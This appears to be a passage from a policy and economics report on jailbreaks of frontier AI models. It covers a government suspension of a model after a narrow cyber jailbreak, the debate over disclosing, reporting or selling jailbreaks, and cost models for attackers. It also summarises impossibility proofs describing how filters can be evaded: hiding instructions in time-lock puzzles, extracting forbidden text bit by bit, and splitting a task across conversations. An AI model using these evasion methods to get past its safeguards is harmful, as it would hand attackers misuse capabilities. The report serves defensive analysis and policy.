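The result sounds a little less harmless in Anthropic's account, in which the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The two descriptions are compatible, because defenders can use a script that triggers a flaw to check whether a repair worked, and attackers can use it as a starting point.

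### The dispute over severity

The government seems to have worried less about these particular flaws than about the model behind the safeguards. An official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level, and that companies would have to bring any that did to the administration first, so that the national security agencies could prepare. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. A gap in Fable's safeguards might therefore give anyone access to those abilities.

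Officials also disliked Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access, instead of dismissing it as isolated.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It tried the report's examples on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The company also said that thousands of hours of testing before launch had found no universal jailbreak. In July, FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak.

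The comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous. But the flaws were easy to find, so the examples can't show whether the same method would have let Fable 5 find flaws that no other model could. That would require a test on much harder code, and nobody seems to have published one. Anthropic says that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

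The thousands of hours of testing are weaker evidence on this point. They help show whether a universal jailbreak was easy to find, but the government had acted on a narrow one. A simple change of framing still worked after all that testing, so the number of hours was a poor guide to how many narrow jailbreaks remained.

Moussouris went further than Anthropic and argued that the researchers had not bypassed a safeguard. Defenders need a model that can repair a flaw, explain why the repair matters and write a test for it. She told Kahn (2026) that the method was easy but that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. She also argued that export controls would not stop attackers from using foreign and open-weight models, many of which she expected to match Mythos within months.

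She is right that the work is useful to defenders, but an attacker can send the same request about somebody else's open-source code. Whether allowing such requests helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on how quickly defenders install the fixes.

CyberScoop reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the administration to restore access. Moussouris acknowledged that the other signers had not yet read the paper, so the letter shows how much they valued the models but provides little evidence about the jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner questioned the government's motives, pointing out that the administration had been openly hostile to Anthropic.

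### How access returned

On 26 June, the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Wider access to Mythos needed further talks. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

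Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also said it would tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards it built in response, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

The main technical change was the new classifier, which passes the requests it blocks to Opus 4.8. But Anthropic had just shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so the classifier took almost nothing away from an attacker looking for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It may matter more for harder vulnerabilities that Opus 4.8 would miss.

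Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that it did, because the classifier also interrupted routine coding and debugging. She had also written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". The classifier's block rate of more than 99% suggests that Anthropic could stop it, but only with the kind of harm to defenders she expected. Anthropic's later updates reduced the interruptions, but it didn't publish how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocked.

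### A large cost from a narrow jailbreak

A more serious finding led to a much milder response a few weeks later. The UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol worked even on long hacking tasks, but the White House approved a wider release on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the model the next day, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research.

The difference in treatment makes it hard to believe that the severity of the jailbreak decided how officials responded. While Fable was offline, an Axios source quoted by Willison (2026) suggested that restoring it might simply require a change of attitude from Anthropic, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". But the cases were not identical. OpenAI had worked to block the reported jailbreaks, had limited the release since 26 June at the government's request and had told officials who its early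 testers were. Officials may also have thought GPT-5.6 less capable than Mythos.

The case shows that a narrow jailbreak can cost a provider a great deal of money, however much or little harm it enables. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its strongest generally available model, just after launch. It said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, all of whom lost access. Neither side has publicly linked an actual attack to the reported method. The losses came from the government's order and from Anthropic's inability to separate foreign users from Americans, so the same jailbreak might have cost very little in another month or at another company.

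One case isn't enough to estimate how often a jailbreak will lead to a ban, but the chance for any one jailbreak is probably low, since jailbreaks are common and no earlier one had led to export controls. 0DIN counted 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut short the testing of Fable 5, so its true number was probably higher.

Even a small chance could affect a provider's budget. If one launch in 50 ended in a suspension that cost $200 million, the average cost would be $4 million per launch. A provider would then have a good reason to spend up to $4 million on preventing it, even if the jailbreaks in question were harmless. (Both figures are invented.)

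### Publishing, reporting or selling

Someone who finds a jailbreak now also has to consider whether revealing it could get a model withdrawn. In July 2026, Pliny claimed to have a method that worked on all leading models but withheld it, citing the risk of more bans. Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed the claim or published the method since. If the method works, withholding it keeps it from people who would copy it, but also from providers who could patch it, and somebody else may discover it independently.

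Publishing a jailbreak gives the finder immediate credit and doesn't require anyone's permission. Customers and policymakers learn that the safeguard has a weakness, and the provider has a strong reason to fix it quickly. Attackers learn about it at the same time. Publishing may be acceptable for a jailbreak that makes a model swear, but it would be reckless for one that produces detailed help with a weapon.

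Private reporting is safer for the public if the provider acts on the report, but it is often difficult. In the AI Frontiers article on disclosure, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) explicitly excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google pointed people to feedback tools in its products, such as a thumbs-down button, which give no way to describe the method behind a harmful answer.

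Someone who finds the right address still takes some risk by reporting a jailbreak. Testing for harmful answers usually breaks the provider's terms of use, and promises not to sue security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Providers also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and a low grade protects their reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may also discourage providers from replying, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence.

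A reply does not guarantee a fix either. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a researcher who reported two Claude jailbreaks, which Anthropic marked as resolved. In November, days before the company's stock market listing, he retried one and found that the identical text still worked. He says Anthropic didn't answer his further reports. This is one person's account, and some of the information he obtained, such as how to make a petrol bomb, is easy to find elsewhere. Still, a provider that marks a jailbreak as resolved should at least be able to block the original wording.

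Selling a jailbreak can pay better than reporting it, particularly when the provider offers no reward. The provider may learn of the jailbreak only after criminals have used it, and their victims suffer most of the harm. *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026) describes a hacker who turned a Claude jailbreak into a commercial service for attacks, and reports that criminals had begun testing and spreading the method.

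Jailbreak sellers have good reason to sell a service instead of the text. A buyer who sees a jailbreak before paying can copy it, and one who can't see it has to trust a criminal. Even after an honest sale, the buyer can resell the text for less. A service lets customers see results while the seller keeps the method hidden. But it also lets the AI provider sign up as a customer and try to trace the accounts behind the service, so selling on a large scale is likely to shorten how long a jailbreak works.

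Anthropic has acknowledged that a lack of well-paid, legitimate channels may push people who find jailbreaks towards the black market. Yet the programme it opened for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the suspension pays nothing. Its bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks pays but requires a non-disclosure agreement, so neither programme offers both payment and the freedom to publish.

### Rules from software security

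Software companies and independent researchers argued for decades over the same choices before settling on coordinated disclosure. Under this practice, someone who finds a flaw tells the company privately, waits for an agreed period, often a few months, while the company prepares a fix, and can then publish. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports to affected companies and helped arrange these delays, so that no single company can keep a flaw secret indefinitely.

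Jailbreaks fit this system imperfectly. A provider can patch its own servers without waiting for millions of users to install an update, so the delay could be shorter. But a patched jailbreak may work again after a little rewording, and the original may still work on another company's model. Publishing a jailbreak's full text after a fix is therefore riskier than publishing the details of an ordinary software flaw.

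Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a reasonable compromise in which full prompts and harmful answers would stay secret, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. Finders could also tell governments and other affected companies. Currently, a finder who has signed one company's non-disclosure agreement may not be free to warn another, even when the same jailbreak works on both companies' models.

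Under this compromise, outsiders would not have the text they need to check that a patch works, but an independent organisation could check it for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them consistently, notify every affected company at once and publish figures on how long fixes take. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, though it can help only if AI companies respond.

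Anthropic's cyber programme already follows much of this model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure after the suspension, since Anthropic's weapons bounty is still secretive. Safety is also a reason for the difference, because software companies can repair a vulnerability that leaks but nobody can recall instructions for a chemical weapon.

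A clearinghouse would need a common way to judge how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for cyber jailbreaks. The rating depends on how much new ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. If the attacker gains nothing beyond what existing tools provide, the rating is 0 regardless of the other factors.

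The same jailbreak's rating can therefore change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that reveals Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then but would score 0 now, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

The jailbreak in Amazon's report would presumably also score 0 based on Anthropic's own tests, although it was easy to find and use. An official who believed the same method could reach Mythos-level abilities would score it much higher. The scale would have made this disagreement easier to identify, but settling it would still have required testing the method on vulnerabilities that weaker models can't find.

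## When attacking pays: cost models and limits in principle

A jailbreak is worth using when each use costs less than the answer is worth, and less than the best alternative way to get a similar answer. The cost of a use is a share of the discovery cost plus whatever the attacker spends on that particular use:

cost per use = (discovery cost ÷ number of uses) + cost of each use

The second part of the cost covers computing, any rewording, and the risk of a ban. If one use in ten ends in a ban and a new account costs $50 in time and money, bans add an average of $5 to the cost of each use.

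Testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed ten minutes to break one model and seven hours to break another. At an assumed $100 an hour, their time would cost about $17 for the first model and $700 for the second. The table shows the cost per use, including $5 for bans.

| Number of uses | 10 minutes to find | 7 hours to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21.67 | $705.00 |
| 10 | $6.67 | $75.00 |
| 100 | $5.17 | $12.00 |
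| 1,000 | $5.02 | $5.70 |

The harder jailbreak costs $700 to discover. Someone who uses it once pays the full amount, but if 1,000 users share it, each pays 70 cents. The 42-fold increase in search time then adds only 68 cents to each use, and most of the cost per use comes from bans.

If the answer is worth $10 to a fraudster, the harder jailbreak is unprofitable at 100 uses but profitable at 1,000. If an open-weight model would give an equally good answer for $4, neither jailbreak is ever worth using, because bans alone cost more than $4 per answer.

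This rule only describes people who weigh costs against benefits. Someone who wants a weapon may think the answer is worth more than any safeguard could make it cost, and will stop only when they run out of money, time or skill. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical weapon-maker has less than $30,000, which buys fewer than 300 hours at this rate. Anthropic's bounty on its final system suggests that contestants would need at least 580 hours on average, or $58,000, to find a universal jailbreak. A more skilled expert might need far less time.

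### How long a jailbreak has to last

The number of uses depends on how many people use a jailbreak each day and how many days it lasts. An attacker breaks even when the lifespan equals the discovery cost divided by the daily profit. If each answer is worth $10 and bans cost $5, each use earns $5, and the jailbreak has to last this long:

| Uses per day | 10 minutes to find | 7 hours to find |
|---|---|---|
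| 1 | 3.3 days | 140 days |
| 20 | 4 hours | 7 days |
| 1,000 | 5 minutes | 3.4 hours |

Someone who uses the harder-to-find jailbreak once a day needs 140 days to break even, and few jailbreaks now seem to last that long, so the added difficulty usually makes the attack unprofitable. Someone who uses it 1,000 times a day breaks even in an afternoon, sooner than the fastest fix any company has disclosed, which took a business day.

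Doubling an attack's discovery cost and halving its lifespan have the same effect on whether it breaks even. But if an attack used 1,000 times a day stays profitable either way, cutting its lifespan from 14 days to 7 prevents 7,000 uses, while raising its discovery cost from $700 to $1,400 prevents none. For an attacker who needs only one answer, though, a patch the next day comes too late, and only making the attack harder to discover would have helped.

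After the first patch, the relevant discovery cost is that of finding a variant that works. If rewording the old jailbreak takes ten minutes, the attacker moves from the right-hand column to the left-hand one.

### Sharing a jailbreak or keeping it secret

A jailbreak's lifespan depends on how many people use it, although the analysis so far has treated the two as independent. Each extra user may set off a classifier or leak the text, so sharing a jailbreak widely gets it patched sooner.

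Suppose a jailbreak costs $700 to find and each user runs it once a day. If nobody used it, the provider would take 100 days on average to notice it. Each user adds a daily chance of detection equal to that of an unused jailbreak, so the average falls to 50 days with one user and 10 days with nine. The provider then needs three days to deploy a patch.

| Users | Days until noticed | Uses per person | Total uses | Discovery cost per use |
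|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 53 | 53 | $13.21 |
| 9 | 10 | 13 | 117 | $5.98 |
| 99 | 1 | 4 | 396 | $1.77 |
| 999 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 3,097 | $0.23 |

A finder who shares a jailbreak loses most of their own access, even though the group as a whole gets far more out of it. The finder therefore has reason to keep it private if they want the answers and to post it if they want an audience. This fits the behavior of the Discord users who asked others not to repost their jailbreaks.

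Nearly all the extra uses in the bottom row happen during the three days it takes to deploy the patch. With an instant patch, the total could never exceed 100 uses, however many people joined. Cutting the patch time from three days to one removes 65% of the uses when 999 people share the jailbreak, but only 4% when one person keeps it private. Detecting the jailbreak twice as fast removes 47% of the lone user's access but under 2% of the group's. A provider should therefore work on patching speed if it is worried about forum posts, and on detection if it is worried about a secretive expert.

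A seller falls between these cases. If each use is worth $1 to a customer and each customer costs $5 to recruit, the seller in this example earns most with about six customers. If the patch took more than five days, each new customer would bring in more than $5 during the patch period alone, and the seller should recruit as many as possible. (All of this assumes that users are equally careless, which real ones aren't.)

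Buyers of software exploits pay heavily for secrecy. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) write in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for ways to break into an iPhone through flaws unknown to Apple. They stress that such prices are for exclusive, working access, and that a flaw alone is worth much less.

### Best shots and weakest links

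Economists have long studied how a group's results depend on the way individual efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the example of a wall defending a city. The city's safety depends on total effort if the builders' combined work sets the wall's strength, on the weakest link if the enemy can climb over the lowest point, and on the best shot if there are several walls and only the highest counts.

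Finding a shareable jailbreak is a best-shot problem, because one success is enough for everybody. If each of 100 people has a 1% chance of finding one this week, the chance that at least one will is 63%. With 500 people, it is 99%.

In Varian's model of this case, the person with the most to gain relative to their costs does all the work and everyone else waits. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that groups tend to underprovide a shared good especially badly under a best-shot rule. When the shared good is a jailbreak, this underprovision benefits everyone outside the group. But the argument depends on searching being a burden, and many hobbyists search for fun, so it probably understates how many jailbreaks they produce.

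Defence across companies is closer to a weakest-link problem. An attacker can choose among companies' models, so protection against a given kind of misuse depends on the least protected model that is good enough for the task. In Varian's weakest-link case, no participant gains by putting in more effort than the participant who cares least does, and adding participants with different costs makes the system less reliable.

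AI companies don't behave quite like this. Some protect their models far better than others, although attackers can choose any of them. One explanation is that the models aren't interchangeable, so protecting the most capable one does some good even if the others are poorly protected. A company may also add safeguards to preserve its reputation or avoid a government order, and it gets those benefits whatever its rivals do.

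Both patterns apply within a single company. An attacker has to get past every separate check on the same exchange, as with several walls in a row. But the company also offers many languages, subjects and older model versions, and an attacker can look for wherever protection is weakest, as with the lowest point in one long wall.

Varian also finds that, in the weakest-link case, making companies liable for every failure doesn't generally lead to the right amount of effort. A negligence rule can, if a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it have to pay. FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard could serve as that standard of care. It would require developers to protect their models against a set of well-known jailbreaks, using defences that other companies have already described and deployed. The standard is deliberately low, but Timm and colleagues think that the strongest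 current safeguards took more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, so a company that starts late may still need some time to meet it.

### How much defence is worth buying

Varian's paper also briefly models a contest between one attacker and one defender, in which the chance of a breach depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The outcome depends on each side's cost of effort divided by what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up, and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacker keeps attacking.

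Suppose both sides pay $100 an hour, a breach would cost the provider $1 million, and the attacker would gain $10,000. The provider's ratio of hourly cost to the amount at stake is 0.0001 and the attacker's is 0.01, so the attacker should give up. This result is hopeful for defenders because it doesn't require a perfect safeguard, but it does require an hour of defence to cancel an hour of attack. If attackers can undo a week of engineering in an afternoon, the provider's effective cost is much higher, and false refusals raise it further.

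Companies also need an incentive to prevent harm. Anderson argues in *Why Information Security is Hard* that perverse incentives cause insecurity at least as much as inadequate technology does. This applies directly to AI providers, who pay for safeguards and lose customers annoyed by them, while most of the damage from misuse falls on other people.

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect its own information. The firm should keep spending until another dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss. For example, a firm might have an expected loss of $10 million if it spends nothing on security. If the first $1 million of spending halves that loss, the second cuts it to a third of the original, and the third to a quarter, then the third million saves only about $830,000. The firm should therefore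 stop at roughly $2 million, even though $3.3 million of expected loss remains.

Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend on security never exceeds 37% of the expected loss under two broad families of assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach. This has become a well-known rule of thumb, but under other plausible assumptions the figure can be close to 100%. They also found that a firm may do best not to protect its most vulnerable information, because doing so would cost too much. That could be one reason providers make little effort to stop models from producing mildly offensive text.

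The rule applies poorly to weapons because Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude catastrophic losses and count only the firm's own losses. If the provider in the example bore a tenth of the $10 million, the first $1 million of security would save it only $500,000, so it wouldn't spend even that first million. A government can raise the amount providers will choose to spend by making them bear more of the loss, through liability or the threat of suspension.

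### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

An example in *Why Information Security is Hard* shows why attackers tend to win against large programs. Brian, the defender, tests for 10 million hours a year and finds 100,000 bugs. Paddy, the attacker, finds one. Because different testers find different bugs, the chance that Brian has already found Paddy's is only 10%, so Paddy will probably win. The 10% figure implies that the program has about a million bugs.

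A provider can sometimes block a whole family of jailbreaks at once. If it had to fix each wording separately, it would be in Brian's position or worse. But if a million jailbreaks belonged to 1,000 equally common families, 100,000 random finds would include about 100 from each, so Brian would almost certainly have seen the family Paddy's jailbreak came from. The attacker's advantage therefore depends on how much each patch blocks. Broad patches also tend to block harmless requests, whereas repairs to ordinary software usually don't interfere with legitimate use.

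Attackers also have less privacy when they look for jailbreaks than when they look for flaws in software they can run themselves. They can test a copy of a web browser at home for months without the maker knowing, but they have to send most attempts on a hosted model to the provider, which can record them and close the account.

A software exploit can also give an attacker direct control of a computer, while a jailbreak usually gives an answer that somebody still has to use. This probably helps explain why no public price for a jailbreak is close to the price of an iPhone exploit.

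The value of both is limited because attackers have other ways in. Even a very good exploit is worth less if an attacker can use a stolen password instead. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 20% of breaches, abusing login details in 22% and phishing in 16%.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

Several papers prove that certain safeguards can't work perfectly. People sometimes cite them as evidence that defence is hopeless, so their assumptions matter.

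In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, whose weight α may be tiny but is more than zero. They also assume that the two parts write differently enough to be told apart. In text written by the bad part, the logarithm of how much likelier the text is under the bad part than under the good part averages at least β per sentence.

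A language model continues whatever text it has received. As the prompt fills with text typical of the bad part, that part becomes a better explanation of what the model is reading, and its weight grows. Each sentence multiplies the odds in its favour by about e^β or more, so enough sentences will overcome any starting weight above zero. The proof guarantees success with a prompt of this length:

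number of sentences = (1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

Here ε is the remaining gap between the model's behaviour and the bad part's. With α at one in a billion, β at 5 and ε at 0.01, the answer is about 5.3 sentences. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences. These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. In their experiment, a safety-trained Llama 2 changed its behaviour after about three sentences, as they had expected. But the experiment tested traits such as agreeableness, not help with weapons.

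They point out that a better-behaved model takes a longer prompt to jailbreak, so a limit on prompt length could help in theory. At these values the limit would have to be a few sentences, which would make the model useless for most work. But the proof covers only the model's own tendencies, so a separate classifier could still block the prompt or answer, and a provider could ban the account.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes three arguments about classifiers. The first uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 proof that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour belongs to some permitted set, unless that set includes every behaviour or none. A filter therefore can't correctly judge all the code a model might read or write. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited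 memory. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that rejects any program it can't verify, though such a filter would reject many harmless ones.

Their second argument assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its output, such as encryption, and that the user knows how to reverse it. A filter that checks only the output can't distinguish an innocent text from a forbidden one in disguise, so it has to allow everything or block everything. The proof fails if the filter also checks the user's request, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that judging the request has its own difficulties.

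The third argument applies to a wider range of filters. A user can split a forbidden task into harmless pieces, request each in a separate conversation and put them together afterwards. A filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot detect the forbidden task. However, the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, and a novice lacks that knowledge. The method therefore suits a competent programmer much better than an amateur trying to make a weapon.

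*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model it protects, as a lightweight classifier does. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of sequential computation. In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle, and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The filter can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one because, unlike the model, it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

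A second proof covers filters on the output, including filters that run longer than the model. It assumes that the harm in an answer can be very hard to recognise. This assumption is realistic for a complicated business plan with a hidden harmful effect, but less realistic for a recipe for a known nerve agent.

Ball and colleagues prove that no such filter can protect certain models, though they concede that the model they construct may be contrived. Nobody has shown that ordinary chatbots solve hidden puzzles in this way. They reply that contrived weaknesses have mattered before, citing a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum in which a thief used a seemingly artificial flaw to steal more than $60 million. Their conclusion applies only to filters that can't see inside the model, so it is an argument for probes and better refusal training rather than against safeguards in general.

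### Possible attacks can still be expensive

Even if every safeguard has a jailbreak, an attacker still has to find it. If each attempt costs 3 cents and a fraction f of the prompts an attacker might try would work, the average search costs 3 cents divided by f. A proof that a jailbreak exists shows only that f is above zero, so the average search could cost $30 if one prompt in a thousand works, or $30 million if one in a billion does.

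Passwords are useful even though every online account has an input that opens it, because that input can be hard to find. A random password of 12 letters and digits has about 3 × 10²¹ possibilities, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 100,000 years. Jailbreaks are easier to find than passwords because many texts work and a near miss can give the attacker a hint. The best evidence of how much easier comes from testers' measurements of the hours and dollars it takes to find one.

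Wolf and colleagues' proof comes closest of those above to showing that an attack is cheap, because it includes a practical way to generate the prompt, but it applies to a model with no other protection. Glukhov and colleagues' most extreme attack would be expensive. They show that even if an output filter allows only two different answers, an attacker can extract a forbidden text one bit at a time, provided the model follows instructions well enough. A text of 5,000 characters at eight bits each would take 40,000 requests. At 3 cents each, the requests would cost $1,200, and if the provider banned the account every 100 requests, the attacker would also need 400 accounts.

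Glukhov and colleagues argue that providers should treat misuse as an ordinary security problem and use access controls and user monitoring alongside filters. Gaynor defends the same approach for software in *The worst truism in information security*. Many valuable defences leave flaws in place but force an attacker to combine several of them, reduce what a successful attack yields, or shorten the time before somebody notices. Layered classifiers, restricted access to the most capable models and account bans all work like this.

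### How automation changes the costs

Automated tools make jailbreaks cheaper to find, but providers can use the tools too. Whether attackers or providers gain more depends largely on how many different kinds of flaw a model has.

Suppose all kinds of flaw are equally common, both sides find them at random, and each patch removes one whole kind. A jailbreak costs $700 to find, and the provider finds and patches 30 before launch. Automation then cuts the cost to $70, so the provider finds 300 for the same money. Some of the jailbreaks an attacker finds will be of a kind the provider has already patched, so the attacker may have to pay to find several before getting one that works. The table shows the average cost of a working jailbreak.

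| Kinds of flaw | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $946 | $1,427 |
| 10,000 | $702 | $72 |

With 100 kinds of flaw, automation makes attacks about 50% more expensive, because the provider finds nearly all the flaws first. With 10,000 kinds, it cuts the cost of attacks by almost 90%. Nobody knows which row is more realistic. On the weaker models in FAR.AI's tests, the expert relied on a small set of effective techniques, which suggests fewer kinds, but the researchers had only 67 techniques to choose from. An automated search that invents new techniques could uncover many more kinds of flaw.

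Finding flaws is also only part of the defender's work. Pesoli and colleagues separate the cost of generating possible software flaws from the costs of checking them, proving that they matter, and preparing, reviewing and releasing a repair. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports of flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, its maker, accepted 22 of them as security vulnerabilities. If an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour spent half an hour to two hours on each report, checking alone would cost $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues expect automation to move the bottleneck from finding flaws to checking and fixing them, especially in open-source projects run by volunteers.

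AI providers are in a better position because they can automate much of the checking and patching, but they can't easily automate the decision about how many harmless requests a patch may block.

Cost figures for automated attacks need the same caution as the hours prize-winners spent. Anthropic reported that the run in which Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The whole campaign of 1,000 runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Pesoli and colleagues estimate an average of at most about $417 to $833 per finding, assuming there were between 24 and 48.

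Automation also changes which defences matter most. A program may send thousands of requests where an expert working by hand might send a few hundred. Suppose an automated search needs 5,000 requests at 3 cents each, or $150. If the provider bans the account every 50 requests and each replacement costs $20, the attacker also pays $2,000 for accounts, 93% of the total. As the labour cost of finding a jailbreak approaches zero, new accounts could become the main expense, and identity checks could deter attackers more than another improvement to the classifier would.
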